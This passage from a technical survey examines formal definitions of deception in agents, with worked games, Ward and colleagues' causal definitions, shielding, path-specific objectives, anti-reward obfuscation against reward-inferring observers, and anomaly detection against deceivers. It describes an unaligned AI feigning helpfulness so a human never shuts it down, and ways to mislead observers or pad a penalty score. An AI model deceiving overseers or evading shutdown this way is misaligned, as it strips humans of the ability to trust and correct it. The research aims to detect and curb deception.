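| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
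| Honest: defend if strong, retreat if weak | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Honest, with a guarantee of no attack | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.9 |

Now suppose the signaller is weak and defends. The proposition is that the signaller is strong.

The signaller meets the intention condition because it would switch to the honest policy if the target were guaranteed not to attack. Its average would then be 3 instead of 2.9. Without the guarantee, honesty gives only 2.8, so preventing an attack is its reason for always defending.

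The target falsely believes that the signaller is strong. It holds back, as it would if it knew the signaller was strong, and it would have attacked if it had known the signaller was weak.

The signaller does not believe that it is strong, because its action does not depend on the proposition; it defends in either case. This conclusion is correct, but the reasoning is odd, since the signaller can see that it is weak. By the same reasoning, a strong signaller that always defends does not believe it is strong either.

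This odd reasoning can also produce a wrong answer. Suppose a guide believes a bridge is safe and tells travellers so, but earns a fee for each crossing and would have told them the same had he known it was dangerous. If the bridge is dangerous, he meets all three conditions and counts as a deceiver, even though he believed what he said. His other decisions, such as whether he crosses the bridge himself, might reveal what he thinks, but only if the model includes them.

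The war game also shows how this definition differs from the measures based on regret and belief error. A signaller that always defends gives the target no information, so the target's probability that the signaller is strong stays at 0.9. Belief misalignment and task regret are therefore both zero. The signaller's policy still counts as deceptive under this definition because it is compared with an honest policy, under which the target would have learned the truth. This is close to Chisholm and Feehan's view of deception by omission.

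### The submarine and the umpire

Two further examples test whether the definition excludes innocent mistakes. In the first, a submarine honestly signals the location of a minefield, but noise garbles the message and the other submarine ends up with a false belief. The signaller intended to influence the other submarine's choice of course. But the course that resulted was not the best outcome for the signaller, so the signaller did not intend it and the intention condition is not met.

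In the second example, a tennis umpire who sees the ball with 99% accuracy honestly calls it "in" and is wrong. The umpire intended the player to accept the call, and the player now has a false belief. But the umpire believed the call, because they acted as though the ball was in and would otherwise have called it "out". The disbelief condition fails, so this isn't deception.

The formal definition does not count the signaller in the submarine example as deceptive, but only because the misunderstanding led to a decision that the signaller did not want. Suppose Steffi told Paul about the talk on "Lewis and the Christians" because she wanted him to come, and he came only because he expected a talk on C. S. Lewis. She intended his decision, his belief was false, and she did not share it, so she meets all three conditions although she never meant to mislead him. Carson's definition requires an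 intention to cause the false belief, while the formal version requires only an intention to cause the decision.

### An earlier definition without intention

*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, a workshop paper by Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), defines an *incentive* to deceive without using belief or intention. At an equilibrium, the signaller has an incentive to influence the target if the target would have decided differently under some worse policy for the signaller. This is an incentive to signal a fact if it would disappear once the target could see the fact directly. It is an incentive to deceive if, in addition, the target acts differently from how it would act if it saw the fact.

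In the paper's main example, an AI system is equally likely to be aligned with a human's preferences or not. It gets 10 if the human leaves it running and −10 if the human shuts it down, plus 1 if it behaves according to its type and −1 otherwise. The human gets 1 for shutting down an unaligned system or leaving an aligned one running, and −1 for a mistake. In equilibrium, the system always helps and the human never shuts it down. The system then averages 10 and the human 0, whereas both would average 1 if the system revealed its type. A human who could see the system's type would shut it down if it were unaligned, so the system has an incentive to deceive.

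The paper also proves that if the signaller affects the target's payoff only through the target's decision, the target does best when the signaller is truthful. A target who sees the fact can still do anything it could have done without seeing it.

This earlier definition also covers side effects. For example, a system that predicts whether a diamond is in a vault earns a reward for giving precise coordinates that the human operator cannot understand, and nothing for a plain answer. The human's conclusion doesn't affect the system's reward, but the system counts as having an incentive to deceive because the human would have learned the truth from a plain answer. The 2023 definition excludes this case because guaranteeing the human's conclusion would not change what the system does.

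A third example is harder to exclude. A system in a nuclear command centre decides whether to pass on an intelligence report that it has not read. It never wants a launch, while the human wants to launch only if the report warns of an incoming attack. If the probability of an attack is below 0.5, the system withholds the report and the human doesn't launch. Ward and colleagues expected a definition based on honesty to exclude this case, since the system does not know what it is hiding. But if the report warns of an attack, the case still seems to meet all three of the 2023 conditions. The system withholds the report to prevent a launch, and the human wrongly acts as though no attack is coming. The system doesn't share that belief, because it would have withheld the report even if it had known about the attack.

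### Reasons, side effects and luck

The 2023 paper takes its account of intention from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. The last part of the account, which says that agents intend the best possible outcome, is a weakness. Suppose that in the war game the target occasionally surrenders for reasons of its own, and that the signaller prefers this to being left alone. Surrender is now the best possible outcome, so the signaller counts as intending surrender, which it cannot influence, and not as intending to prevent an attack. Its bluff would therefore no longer count as deception.

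Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, correct this by asking which outcomes an agent intends in which settings. Let π be the agent's policy and π̂ an alternative. The agent intends a set of outcomes Y in a set of settings W if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed in W as π would have made it]

and no smaller Y or W would satisfy the inequality. In words, once the agent has a guarantee of these outcomes, the alternative is at least as good.

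The set Y must be minimal, which excludes side effects. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. Guaranteeing him the money would remove his reason for the fire, whether or not the car burns, so he intended only to get the money. Y can contain several outcomes. Someone might give to charity to help people, impress friends and get a tax deduction, when no single benefit would have been enough. That person intends all three benefits, but the newsletter they receive afterwards is a side effect.

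Under the refined definition, the signaller in the war game intends to prevent an attack only when it is weak, because a strong signaller would have been safe under the honest policy too.

The game has a second equilibrium that shows why this matters. The signaller always retreats, and the target attacks only if the signaller defends. A weak signaller again leaves the target with a false belief, but an honest weak signaller would also retreat. The 2023 wording still counts this as deception, because the signaller adopts the policy as a whole to prevent attacks. Under the refined definition, the signaller intends to prevent an attack only when it is strong, and the target's belief is then true, so there is no deception. This seems the better answer.

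### The alternative policy

What an agent intends by an action depends on which alternative the action is compared with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Another job would pay the same but please his parents instead. If the alternative is not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend, but if it is the other job, he intends only to impress her.

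In the war game, whether the signaller deceives anyone can depend on which alternative policy its own is compared with. The calculation above used the honest policy, but suppose the only alternative is to always retreat. Even with a guarantee of no attack, retreating earns 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1, less than the 2.9 from always defending. The guarantee would not change the signaller's choice, so the signaller does not count as intending to prevent an attack, and its bluff is not deception.

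The lie to the optimistic buyer, who would visit even if the seller said nothing, raises the same problem. Compared with silence, the lie changes nothing, so the seller does not intend the visit. Compared with telling the truth, the lie causes a visit that the truth would have prevented, so the seller intends it and deceives the buyer. Sobel disagrees with Abdulhai and colleagues about the same choice of baseline when measuring loss.

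Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using a natural default, such as doing nothing, and sometimes adding what society sees as the moral choice. For deception, an honest policy is a sensible comparison, but someone has to decide what honesty requires. That is easy in the war game but much harder when a speaker can choose from thousands of true statements.

### Inferring beliefs and intentions from behaviour

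Ward and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour may not be enough to identify an agent's beliefs and intentions, and that treating belief as all or nothing loses precision. In the house sale, the buyer visits whenever the probability that the house is good is above one third, so a buyer at 0.34 counts as believing that the house is good, as does a buyer at 0.99. If the possible loss from a visit grew from 5 to 50, the first buyer would stay home and no longer count as believing this, despite having learned nothing about the house. A buyer who would visit any house counts as having no belief about its quality, so nobody could deceive that buyer about it.

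The 2024 paper gives conditions under which an observer can infer an agent's intentions from its behaviour. The observer fixes an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. This test agrees with the definition based on the agent's own utilities if the agent responds optimally to every possible change and switches policies when the alternative is equally good. Few real systems meet these conditions exactly.

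The test gives a sensible answer for agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it kept moving right, so the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end of the level when a coin was in front of it. Ward and colleagues say a complete test is infeasible in practice because it would have to check every minimal set of outcomes that includes getting the coin.

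The results for the language model GPT-4 are less clear. When a user asked about chewing aspirin for a heart attack, GPT-4 told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin, which suggests that it had intended to get the user to seek help. In another test, it translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, this means that it had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

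Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, in which case it had not intended to teach this. Or it may have understood the text all along, and the added sentence only changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm, in which case it may have intended to. Both explanations fit the behaviour, so the test cannot distinguish between them. A test for deception would have the same problem, because a sentence that guarantees the listener's decision may also change how the model interprets the conversation.

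### Removing the causal path

A definition based on a causal graph suggests preventing deception by training the agent as if its actions could not affect the target's decision. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) developed this idea for MDPs with a "delicate" part of the state, such as a person's beliefs, that the agent should not use as a means to an end. A path-specific objective gives the agent credit only for effects that do not pass through that part. During training, the delicate variables take the values they would have had under some default behaviour.

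In one illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route, and the agent could push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them and earns 10. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person will stay where they are, so it takes the long route.

But if the person falls into the river by accident, the path-specific agent takes the short route. An agent trained this way not to influence beliefs would presumably also exploit a false belief it had not set out to cause.

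*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tested the method on the war game by removing the arrow from the signaller's action to the target's decision. The signaller can then affect only the payoff of 1 it gets for doing what suits its strength, so it learns the honest policy of defending when strong and retreating when weak.

Their second game shows the drawback. A number X is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the target bets on it after hearing a report from the signaller, who knows X. The signaller usually gains when the target is right, but with probability 0.1 it gains more if the target bets on the next number up, with 0 following 2. An honest signaller always reports X, and a deceptive one reports the next number whenever it would gain more from that bet. A target that trusts a deceptive signaller is still right 90% of the time, compared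 with a third of the time by guessing, so it does best to follow the report.

In this game the signaller can earn utility only through the target's bet. When the researchers removed the arrow by which reports reach the target, every report became equally good and the agent learned nothing. Honest reports and lies use the same arrow, so removing it takes away the incentive for both. Sahbane and colleagues say the method also stops an agent from persuading, teaching or coordinating with people.

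Removing the incentive does not rule out false beliefs as a side effect either. Farquhar and colleagues simulated a recommendation system whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them. The path-specific objective slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method also requires a correct causal graph. In problems with more than one step, experiments alone cannot identify the effects the method relies on, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions.

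### Shielding

The second remedy, shielding, leaves the graph unchanged and rejects deceptive policies. Sahbane and colleagues' version starts from a policy known to be safe. Whenever training produces a better policy, a program checks the three conditions for deception in every setting of the game, using the safe policy as the alternative. If the new policy deceives in any setting, the shield rejects it. Otherwise it becomes the new safe policy.

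| Training method | War game | Betting game |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | Deceptive, highest utility | Deceptive, highest utility |
| Path removed | Honest, best honest utility | Not deceptive, but learns nothing |
| Shielding | Honest, best honest utility | Honest, best honest utility |

Shielding did better in the betting game because it evaluates whole policies, so it can accept an honest report and reject a false one. The paper's summary that shielding "tends to achieve higher reward" rests on this one game, since the two methods tied in the other. Both games last a single step, the target's policy never changes, and one can find the best policies by hand. The experiment shows that a program can use the definition to block a deceptive policy, but it doesn't show that training would find good honest policies in a harder game.

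The exhaustive check is the main obstacle to using shielding more widely. The betting game has only 3 × 2 = 6 settings, but an environment with ten random yes-or-no events per step would have 2²⁰⁰ after twenty steps. Sahbane and colleagues suggest checking a random sample instead, but this could miss rare lies. Even in the betting game, where the deceptive signaller lies in a tenth of runs, a sample of twenty runs has about a 12% chance of containing no lies.

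The shield also requires its designers to supply a safe starting policy and to name the proposition that the program checks. If that proposition covers only the signaller's strength, the signaller could still deceive the target about its allies.

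## Naive, suspicious and learning observers

A seller who calls every house good will mislead a buyer who trusts sellers, but not one who knows that this seller says the same about every house. Most of the definitions so far need a model of the target, and the choice of model can determine whether the same act counts as deceptive.

### What an informed listener can lose

Consider an informed listener, who knows the speaker's policy and updates by Bayes' rule. The policy gives the probability P(m | s) of each message m in each state s. After hearing m, the listener's probability for s is P(s) P(m | s) / P(m). Weighting this by the chance of hearing m and adding up over all messages gives

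Σ P(m) P(s | m) = Σ P(s) P(m | s) = P(s)

The last step holds because the probabilities of the messages in any one state add up to 1. So the listener's beliefs after hearing a message equal the prior on average. If one message raises the buyer's belief that a house is good, another must lower it.

An informed listener also cannot do worse on average by listening, because it can always ignore the speaker. Given any message, its best action has at least as high an expected value as the action it would have chosen from its prior alone, so its average task regret is never positive.

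Suppose the seller says "good" about every house. An informed buyer's belief remains at 0.3, so this buyer stays home and has zero regret. A naive buyer's belief rises to 0.89, so this buyer visits every house. The naive buyer's average regret is 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 5 = 0.5, a loss.

A seller who is sometimes honest can gain more from an informed buyer. The next table adds a seller who praises every good house and 80% of the bad ones, and a seller who always tells the truth.

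| Seller's policy | Informed buyer's belief after praise | Naive buyer's average regret | Informed buyer's average regret | Informed buyer's average regret if the house is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises every house | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Praises good houses and four bad ones in five | 0.35 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 4 |
| Praises only good houses | 1.00 | −3 | −3 | 0 |

About 65% of the praise from the seller in the middle row is false. The informed buyer knows this and still visits every time, because a belief of 0.35 is just above the threshold of one third. The buyer gains slightly on average but loses heavily whenever the house is bad.

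Belief error gives a different result for those same bad houses. The informed buyer starts with a probability of 0.7 for the truth. This falls to 0.65 after praise but rises to 1 when the seller admits that the house is bad, for an average of about 0.72. The speaker sends the messages that raise an informed listener's probability for a state more often in that state than in others. The probability of the truth, averaged over the messages sent in any one state, therefore never falls. Task regret in that state can still be positive, because a small change in belief can lead the listener to choose a worse action.

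### Can deception survive in equilibrium?

The seller in the middle row would gain by breaking the policy and praising the fifth bad house too, because only praise brings a visit. A buyer who expects this will ignore all praise. In signalling games, this outcome is called a "babbling" equilibrium. The seller could keep the buyer's trust only if something outside the conversation, such as a reputation built over many sales, enforced the occasional honesty.

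Sobel notes that babbling can involve constant lying. If every seller says "good", each owner of a bad house lies, but nobody is deceived because the buyer ignores the message. In other equilibria, deception in Sobel's sense can occur even when the receiver fully understands the sender's strategy. The sender only needs to know something the receiver does not, and to send a message that leaves the receiver further from the truth than another message would have. Sobel finds that equilibrium play is typically deceptive in zero-sum games where a player with private information moves first and sometimes randomises.

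In *Towards a Theory of Deception*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2005) define deception as choosing actions to induce erroneous inferences and take advantage of them. A player who perfectly understands an opponent's strategy makes no erroneous inferences, so under this definition nobody can deceive that player.

The two positions differ on what counts as an error. The informed buyer who visits a bad house at a belief of 0.35 has reasoned correctly from the evidence but been unlucky. For Sobel, the seller has deceived this buyer by choosing the less revealing message. Ettinger and Jehiel would find no deception, because the buyer's inference was sound. Sobel's answer is closer to ordinary usage, since people who know that some sellers lie still say that a particular seller deceived them.

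### A target who knows only averages

Ettinger and Jehiel's targets know correctly how others behave on average over a group of situations, but they mistakenly treat all the situations in a group as if they were alike.

One of their examples is the belief that liars avoid eye contact. Sincere people always look others in the eye. Manipulative people dislike doing so and bother only when they want something. Suppose half of all people are manipulative and a tenth of encounters involve a favour. Over all encounters, a manipulative person makes eye contact a tenth of the time. Someone who knows only this average will conclude from eye contact that the other person is sincere with probability

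0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.91

When a favour is at stake, however, everyone makes eye contact, so the correct probability is still 0.5. The observer's belief has risen after an action that everyone takes, which could never happen to an informed observer.

This also suggests how a buyer might become naive. Sellers say many routine things about a house, such as its address and number of rooms, and these are nearly always true. If 95% of sellers' statements are true, a buyer who remembers only that figure will assign a probability of 0.95 to the claim that a house is "good", even though this is the one claim sellers have a reason to fake.

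Ettinger and Jehiel show that such a target can lose even in a zero-sum game, where a rational player can guarantee a certain result. In their example, two players play the following game twice. Each number is the amount the row player wins from the column player.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 3 |
| Down | 0 | 7 |
| Bottom | 5.5 | 0 |

If both players are rational, the row player wins 70/9 ≈ 7.8 on average over the two rounds. Suppose instead that the row player is equally likely to be rational or coarse, where a coarse player knows only the opponent's average behaviour over both rounds. The column player knows each type's average behaviour but not what it does in each round. In equilibrium, the coarse row player plays Up twice and the rational one plays Up and then Down.

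The column player therefore expects Up every time from the coarse type and half the time from the rational type. After seeing Up in the first round, the column player raises the probability of the coarse type from 1/2 to 2/3, although both types always open with Up. The column player plays Left and then Right, expecting another Up. The rational row player instead plays Down and wins 5 + 7 = 12. Opening with Bottom would have won 5.5, so the rational player gives up half a point in the first round by deceiving and recovers it in the second. The column player loses 10 on average.

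The theory, which Ettinger and Jehiel published in revised form as *A Theory of Deception* (2010), does not explain how people come to group situations. Jehiel (2026) still leaves this question for future work in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*. Without an answer, a modeller can explain almost any mistake by choosing a grouping after the fact.

Experiments give the theory some support. In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2021) had senders advise receivers over several periods, one of which mattered most. About 25% of the time, malevolent senders told the truth until that key period and then lied, and this tactic earned more than their other tactics. Most receivers did not become more cautious at the key period if they had seen no lie before it. The results did not match the standard equilibrium, but they fitted a model in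 which three quarters of people reason coarsely. That proportion may not carry over to other settings.

### Observers who use inverse reinforcement learning

An observer may also know more than the agent assumes. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) considers forest rangers whose patrols could reveal to poachers where the animals are. In an older method, the rangers act as randomly as possible while still earning some minimum reward. This randomness is in the agent's actions, whereas the entropy measures used for hiding a goal concern the observer's beliefs.

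Chirra and colleagues prove that this method fails against a common form of inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that agents choose with some randomness but favour better options. An observer that knows how often the agent takes each action in each state recovers a reward function that ranks all policies in the same order as the real one. This holds for any minimum reward above what completely random behaviour would earn.

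A single choice between three sites, worth 1, 2 and 3 to the rangers, shows why. The most random policy with a given average reward visits each site with a probability proportional to exp(λ × value), where λ depends on the minimum reward. If λ is 0.1, the rangers visit the sites 30%, 33% and 37% of the time. This is almost completely random, but the rangers still visit more valuable sites more often, and the logarithms of the frequencies rise in equal steps, as the values do. Poachers would need to see roughly two thousand visits to tell 33% from 37% reliably, so the proof describes an observer with a great deal of data. In the paper's simulations of longer tasks, however, ten recorded runs were enough for the observer to find a policy almost as good as the best one.

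Chirra and colleagues propose giving the agent an "anti-reward", which is high for actions that the best policy avoids. The agent maximises the anti-reward while earning at least the required minimum of real reward. If the rangers must average a real reward of at least 2, one of the best policies is to visit the least and most valuable sites equally often and never visit the middle one. An observer would conclude that the least valuable site matters as much as the most valuable.

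On randomly generated MDPs, the correlation between the real rewards and those the observer recovered was 0.98 for the older method and between 0.43 and 0.77 for versions of the new one. On a small grid of slippery ice with holes, it was 0.90 for the older method and between 0.17 and 0.46 for the new one.

Chirra and colleagues also tested observers who knew that the agent was deceptive. These observers divided the places it visited into clusters, picked one cluster at random or the most visited one, and looked for a reward function that explained only that cluster. This worked worse than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The result is weak evidence that the new method would still deceive a suspicious observer, because picking a cluster is a crude strategy. An informed observer would ask which real rewards would have led the anti-reward algorithm to produce this behaviour. Chirra and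 colleagues did not test such an observer, though they call for more research on learning rewards from deceptive behaviour.

### Levels of reasoning

An observer who works backwards from the deceiver's plan needs a model of how the deceiver thinks about observers. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) studies agents who can model each other's thinking only up to a limit. Its framework, ℵ-IPOMDP, extends the interactive POMDP, in which agents hold beliefs about each other.

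An agent at level −1 does not model other agents. A level 0 agent assumes others are at level −1, a level 1 agent assumes they are at level 0, and so on. Each agent can therefore predict what lower-level agents will do, but cannot correctly interpret an agent at its own level or above.

In this framework, a policy is deceptive if it meets three conditions: no other policy would earn the deceiver more, the policy makes the victim consider a wrong type of opponent at least as likely as the true one for some period, and the victim then acts in the deceiver's favour. Alon and colleagues measure harm as the victim's earnings minus what a reasoner one level above the deceiver would have earned. A negative value means harm, the reverse of the sign for task regret. For example, a naive buyer who visits a bad house because the seller praises everything earns −5. A buyer who saw through the praise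 would have stayed home and earned 0, so the measure is −5 − 0 = −5.

The victim cannot calculate this, because it would have to reason like someone more sophisticated than itself. Alon and colleagues instead use the reward the victim received minus the reward it expected. In the house sale, this difference is −13.36 for the buyer, which makes the harm look much greater. The difference would also be negative for a buyer who was unlucky rather than deceived.

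#### The ultimatum game

In the main test, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money in each of twelve rounds. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing for that round. The level 0 receiver believes that senders either make random offers or start near zero and raise their offers when refused. Refusing makes sense against a sender who will raise the offer, but the receiver does best to accept any offer from a random sender.

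The level 1 sender exploits this by opening with a fairly high offer. Since a sender who starts near zero would almost never do that, the receiver concludes that the offers are random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is equally likely to produce any sequence of offers, so a long run of low ones looks no more suspicious than any other. The sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected, and the receiver still believed the offers were random.

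The receiver applies Bayes' rule correctly throughout, but it fails because its list of possible opponents does not include the real one. The guarantee for informed listeners therefore does not apply.

The ℵ-mechanism gives the receiver two further checks for each type of opponent it can imagine:

- **Typical behaviour.** The receiver simulates that type and compares how well the simulated and real sequences compress with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. A long run of identical offers compresses far better than random ones usually do.
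- **Expected reward.** The receiver checks whether its total reward so far is within the range that the type would normally produce.

If every type fails the checks, the receiver concludes that it faces an opponent it cannot model and refuses all further offers. This lowers both players' earnings, so it works as a threat. The sender can predict the checks and still pretends to be random, but it now has to vary its offers and let the receiver earn a plausible amount. In the examples reported, the ratio of the sender's total earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. Under most settings, the greedier of the two senders preferred not to play.

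With strict settings, the checks also misclassified truly random senders as deceivers, and the receiver then refused offers it should have accepted. Some settings cut the receiver's earnings against the deceptive sender by more than half. No setting was best against all opponents.

#### The zero-sum game

In the other test, a row player may know which of two payoff tables is in use, while a column player has to guess from the row player's moves. A level 1 row player who knows the table opens with a move typical of the other table. The level 0 column player then picks a column that seems safe but loses 4 per round. A level 2 column player recognizes the trick and wins 2 per round.

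Here the ℵ-mechanism protects the row player, who was the original deceiver. The row player notices that the column player is not behaving like a level 0 opponent and switches to the move with the best worst-case payoff, which is also the honest move. The column player responds by choosing the safe column, and both players get 0.

These results show that a victim can limit its losses without understanding the trick, at least in small simulated games. However, detecting an anomaly is not a good test for deception, because an anomaly can also come from a wrong prior, an opponent's mistake or unexpected generosity. The standard version of the reward check raises an alarm even when the receiver earns more than expected. Alon and colleagues compare an overactive detector to paranoia.

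### When the observer learns from experience

Unlike the police in Ornik and Topcu's example, an observer who watches the same agent repeatedly can learn its policy without a theory of how it reasons.

In May 2026, Cao and colleagues tested path-planning agents against a neural network that kept learning during the test. The network was first trained on honest paths. In each of 400 rounds, it received roughly the first half of the agent's path and estimated the probability of each of five goals. It then received the full path and the true goal, and was updated.

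The ambiguity model of Liu and colleagues did well at first, because the network had seen only direct paths. Its advantage shrank steadily as the network learned to recognize its paths, and the same happened to Lewis and Miller's later method. By the last round, the network identified the true goal early in the path. An agent that adjusted its policy after every round also fell behind, because it was always responding to an observer that had already improved. Cao and colleagues plot these declines without giving exact figures.

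Their own method also adjusts the policy from which the agent starts adapting, using feedback from several rounds to anticipate how the observer will change. It kept the observer's probability for the true goal lowest throughout, though its paths were slightly longer. But when pirates used the network's predictions to chase the agent, they caught every kind of agent more often as the network learned, including this one, although its performance declined more slowly. The agent also had the unusual advantage of seeing the observer's estimates after every round.

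The paper is inconsistent about whether the true goal changed between rounds. If it stayed the same, the network could have learned to predict that goal largely regardless of the path, and the results would overstate how quickly deceptive paths stop working.

The result for informed listeners shows that concealment can last only if the agent is equally likely to take the same path for every goal. Otherwise, an observer who knows the policy learns something from the path. In the robbers' city, driving four blocks north is part of a shortest route to all three banks. If the robbers always start this way, the police learn nothing during those four blocks, however many robberies they have watched. A trip to the western decoy works only until the police notice that it usually comes before a robbery in the east. The rangers' randomised patrols fail in the same way, because how often the rangers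 visit each site depends on its value.

### Which observer should a definition use?

One option is to score every speaker against a fixed naive observer, as Abdulhai and colleagues do with their naive listener. The calculation is simple and repeatable, and the same words always get the same score. This method also identifies a dishonest seller as deceptive even after buyers stop believing them, whereas a score based on real buyers could fall just because the seller had become notorious.

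However, assuming a naive observer can give the wrong answer about who is misled. Suppose a suspicious buyer thinks that sellers call good houses bad to save them for friends. A seller who knows this can mislead the buyer into visiting a bad house by calling it bad. For a naive listener, the belief that the house is good falls from 0.30 to 0.02, so belief misalignment is −0.28 and the seller looks honest. Ettinger and Jehiel make a similar point about poker, where the biggest wins are said to come from holding a strong hand while others think you are bluffing.

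Scoring against the actual observer handles this case correctly and gives a better estimate of harm. But nobody can see what an actual observer believes, observers differ, and they change as they learn. The same praise would deceive one buyer but not another, so two sellers with identical policies could get different scores because their customers differ.

Sobel's definition uses the speaker's model of the listener instead. By this definition, the seller who exploits the suspicious buyer is deceptive, and so is one who lies in the hope of being believed, even if the buyer isn't fooled. The definition suits planners such as Ornik and Topcu's, whose model of the observer is written into the program. It is much harder to apply to a trained neural network, which may have no explicit model of its listener.

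The fixed naive observer is the most practical choice for comparing or training systems, provided that researchers also test the systems against suspicious and learning observers. A low deception score against only one of these observers may mean that the system has found a different way to mislead. There is no good substitute for evidence about what a person believed when deciding whether that person was harmed.

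## Adding deception to the objective of a planner or learner

Once researchers have chosen a measure of deception and an observer, they can include the deception score in an agent's objective. The bank robbers' planner adds the score to the reward to encourage deception, while a company training a sales assistant subtracts the score to discourage it.

### Four kinds of objective

The simplest method is a weighted sum:

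(1 − w) × reward + w × deception

At w = 0 the agent optimizes only reward, and at w = 1 only deception. Liu and colleagues' irrationality model has this form, with α as the weight. Reversing the sign of the deception term turns it into a penalty. Dividing the objective by 1 − w then gives the usual form, reward − λ × deception, where λ = w / (1 − w).

A regulariser is an extra term that scores the whole policy, for example by how often the agent visits each state. A constraint limits one quantity while the agent optimises another. Savas and colleagues' driver had to arrive within a time limit, which is a constraint on reward, and was otherwise free to deceive.

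The house sale shows how a penalty works. Suppose the seller earns 1 for a visit and loses λ times the belief misalignment. The house is bad, and the buyer is naive and starts with a belief of 0.3.

| Seller's message | Reward | Misalignment | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The house is good" | 1 | 0.59 | 0.41 | −0.18 |
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "The house is bad" | 0 | −0.28 | 0.28 | 0.56 |

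The seller lies when λ is below about 1.15 (w = 0.54) and admits the house is bad when λ is above it. Silence is never the best choice, because misalignment is negative when the buyer learns something true, which turns the penalty into a bonus.

A constraint can give a different result. Suppose the seller must keep average misalignment over all houses at or below zero. True statements lower the average, so they can offset lies. A seller who describes every good house truthfully can call 61% of the bad ones good and still meet the limit. Applying the limit to each conversation separately would prevent this. Shielding is similarly strict because it rejects a policy that deceives in any setting.

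### Scales and memory

The weights can't be interpreted until both quantities have comparable scales. If the seller's commission is 1,000 instead of 1, λ must be above 1,150 to stop the same lie. The entropy of the police's beliefs about three banks is at most 1.58 bits, while the robbers' reward may be in dollars or minutes. Rescaling both quantities to between 0 and 1 makes the weight easier to interpret, but the result then depends on the highest and lowest values chosen for each. A constraint avoids the need to convert between units, since a limit on travel time can stay in minutes.

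A second problem is that an MDP's reward depends only on the current state and action, but the effect of a message also depends on what the listener already believes. The first time the seller calls a bad house good, the naive buyer's belief that it is good rises from 0.30 to 0.89. If the seller repeats the claim, the belief rises only to 0.99. The same message about the same house therefore increases the buyer's error by 0.59 the first time and 0.10 the second. Ornik and Topcu add the listener's belief to the state, so the score again depends only on the current state and action.

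Nobody can list every belief a person might form in a conversation, so Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) have a language model choose each utterance based on the full dialogue so far. They calculate the reward and the penalty after the conversation ends. The model gets one number for the whole conversation and has to learn by trial and error which utterances contributed to it.

Their misalignment score divides by the number of utterances, so a speaker trained on it can lower its penalty by adding unrelated remarks. If the seller in the table follows the lie with four such remarks, the penalty weight needed to make a one-sentence admission more attractive than this padded lie rises from 1.15 to about 2.5.

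### Derivation: a regret penalty is a reward for helping

Task regret is C − L, where C is the reward the listener would have earned by acting on its prior belief and L is the reward it earned after the conversation. If R is the speaker's own reward, a speaker with a regret penalty maximises the average of

R − λ(C − L) = R + λL − λC

The speaker's messages can't change C, because C describes what the listener would have done without them. The last term is therefore the same for every policy, and removing it does not affect which policy is best. So the speaker maximises R + λL, its own reward plus a share of the listener's.

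This assumes the speaker influences the listener only through the conversation. A seller who paints over damp before the buyer arrives, or advertises the house in advance, could change the buyer's prior and therefore C.

Part of the earlier dispute about baselines is therefore irrelevant to this kind of training, although the baseline still matters for deciding whether to call a speaker deceptive. Sobel's loss against the best message replaces C with the reward the listener would have earned after the most helpful message. For a listener with fixed responses, that reward is also a constant, so a linear penalty on either measure produces the same best policy.

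The derivation also shows that a linear regret penalty rewards helpfulness rather than honesty. The seller who falsely called a small house big, and so led the buyer to a house with enough bedrooms, had a regret of −10, so the penalty gives this seller a bonus of 10λ for the lie.

The term −λ max(C − L, 0) penalises only positive regret. It gives different results because the speaker gains nothing by helping. Suppose a seller wants to save a good house for a friend and earns 1 if the buyer stays home. With λ = 0.2, the two penalties compare as follows.

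| Seller's message about a good house | Seller's own reward | Regret | Total, linear penalty | Total, positive regret only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "The house is good" | 0 | −10 | 2 | 0 |

The linear penalty makes the seller recommend the house, which is better if speakers have a duty to inform. The other penalty lets the seller keep quiet, which is better if speakers have a right to stay silent.

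However, penalising only positive regret can fail to penalise lies told alongside useful truths. The seller who truthfully praised a house but falsely promised free parking had a regret of −8, compared with −10 if the seller had not mentioned parking. The lie increases the linear penalty by 2λ, but the penalty on positive regret stays at zero.

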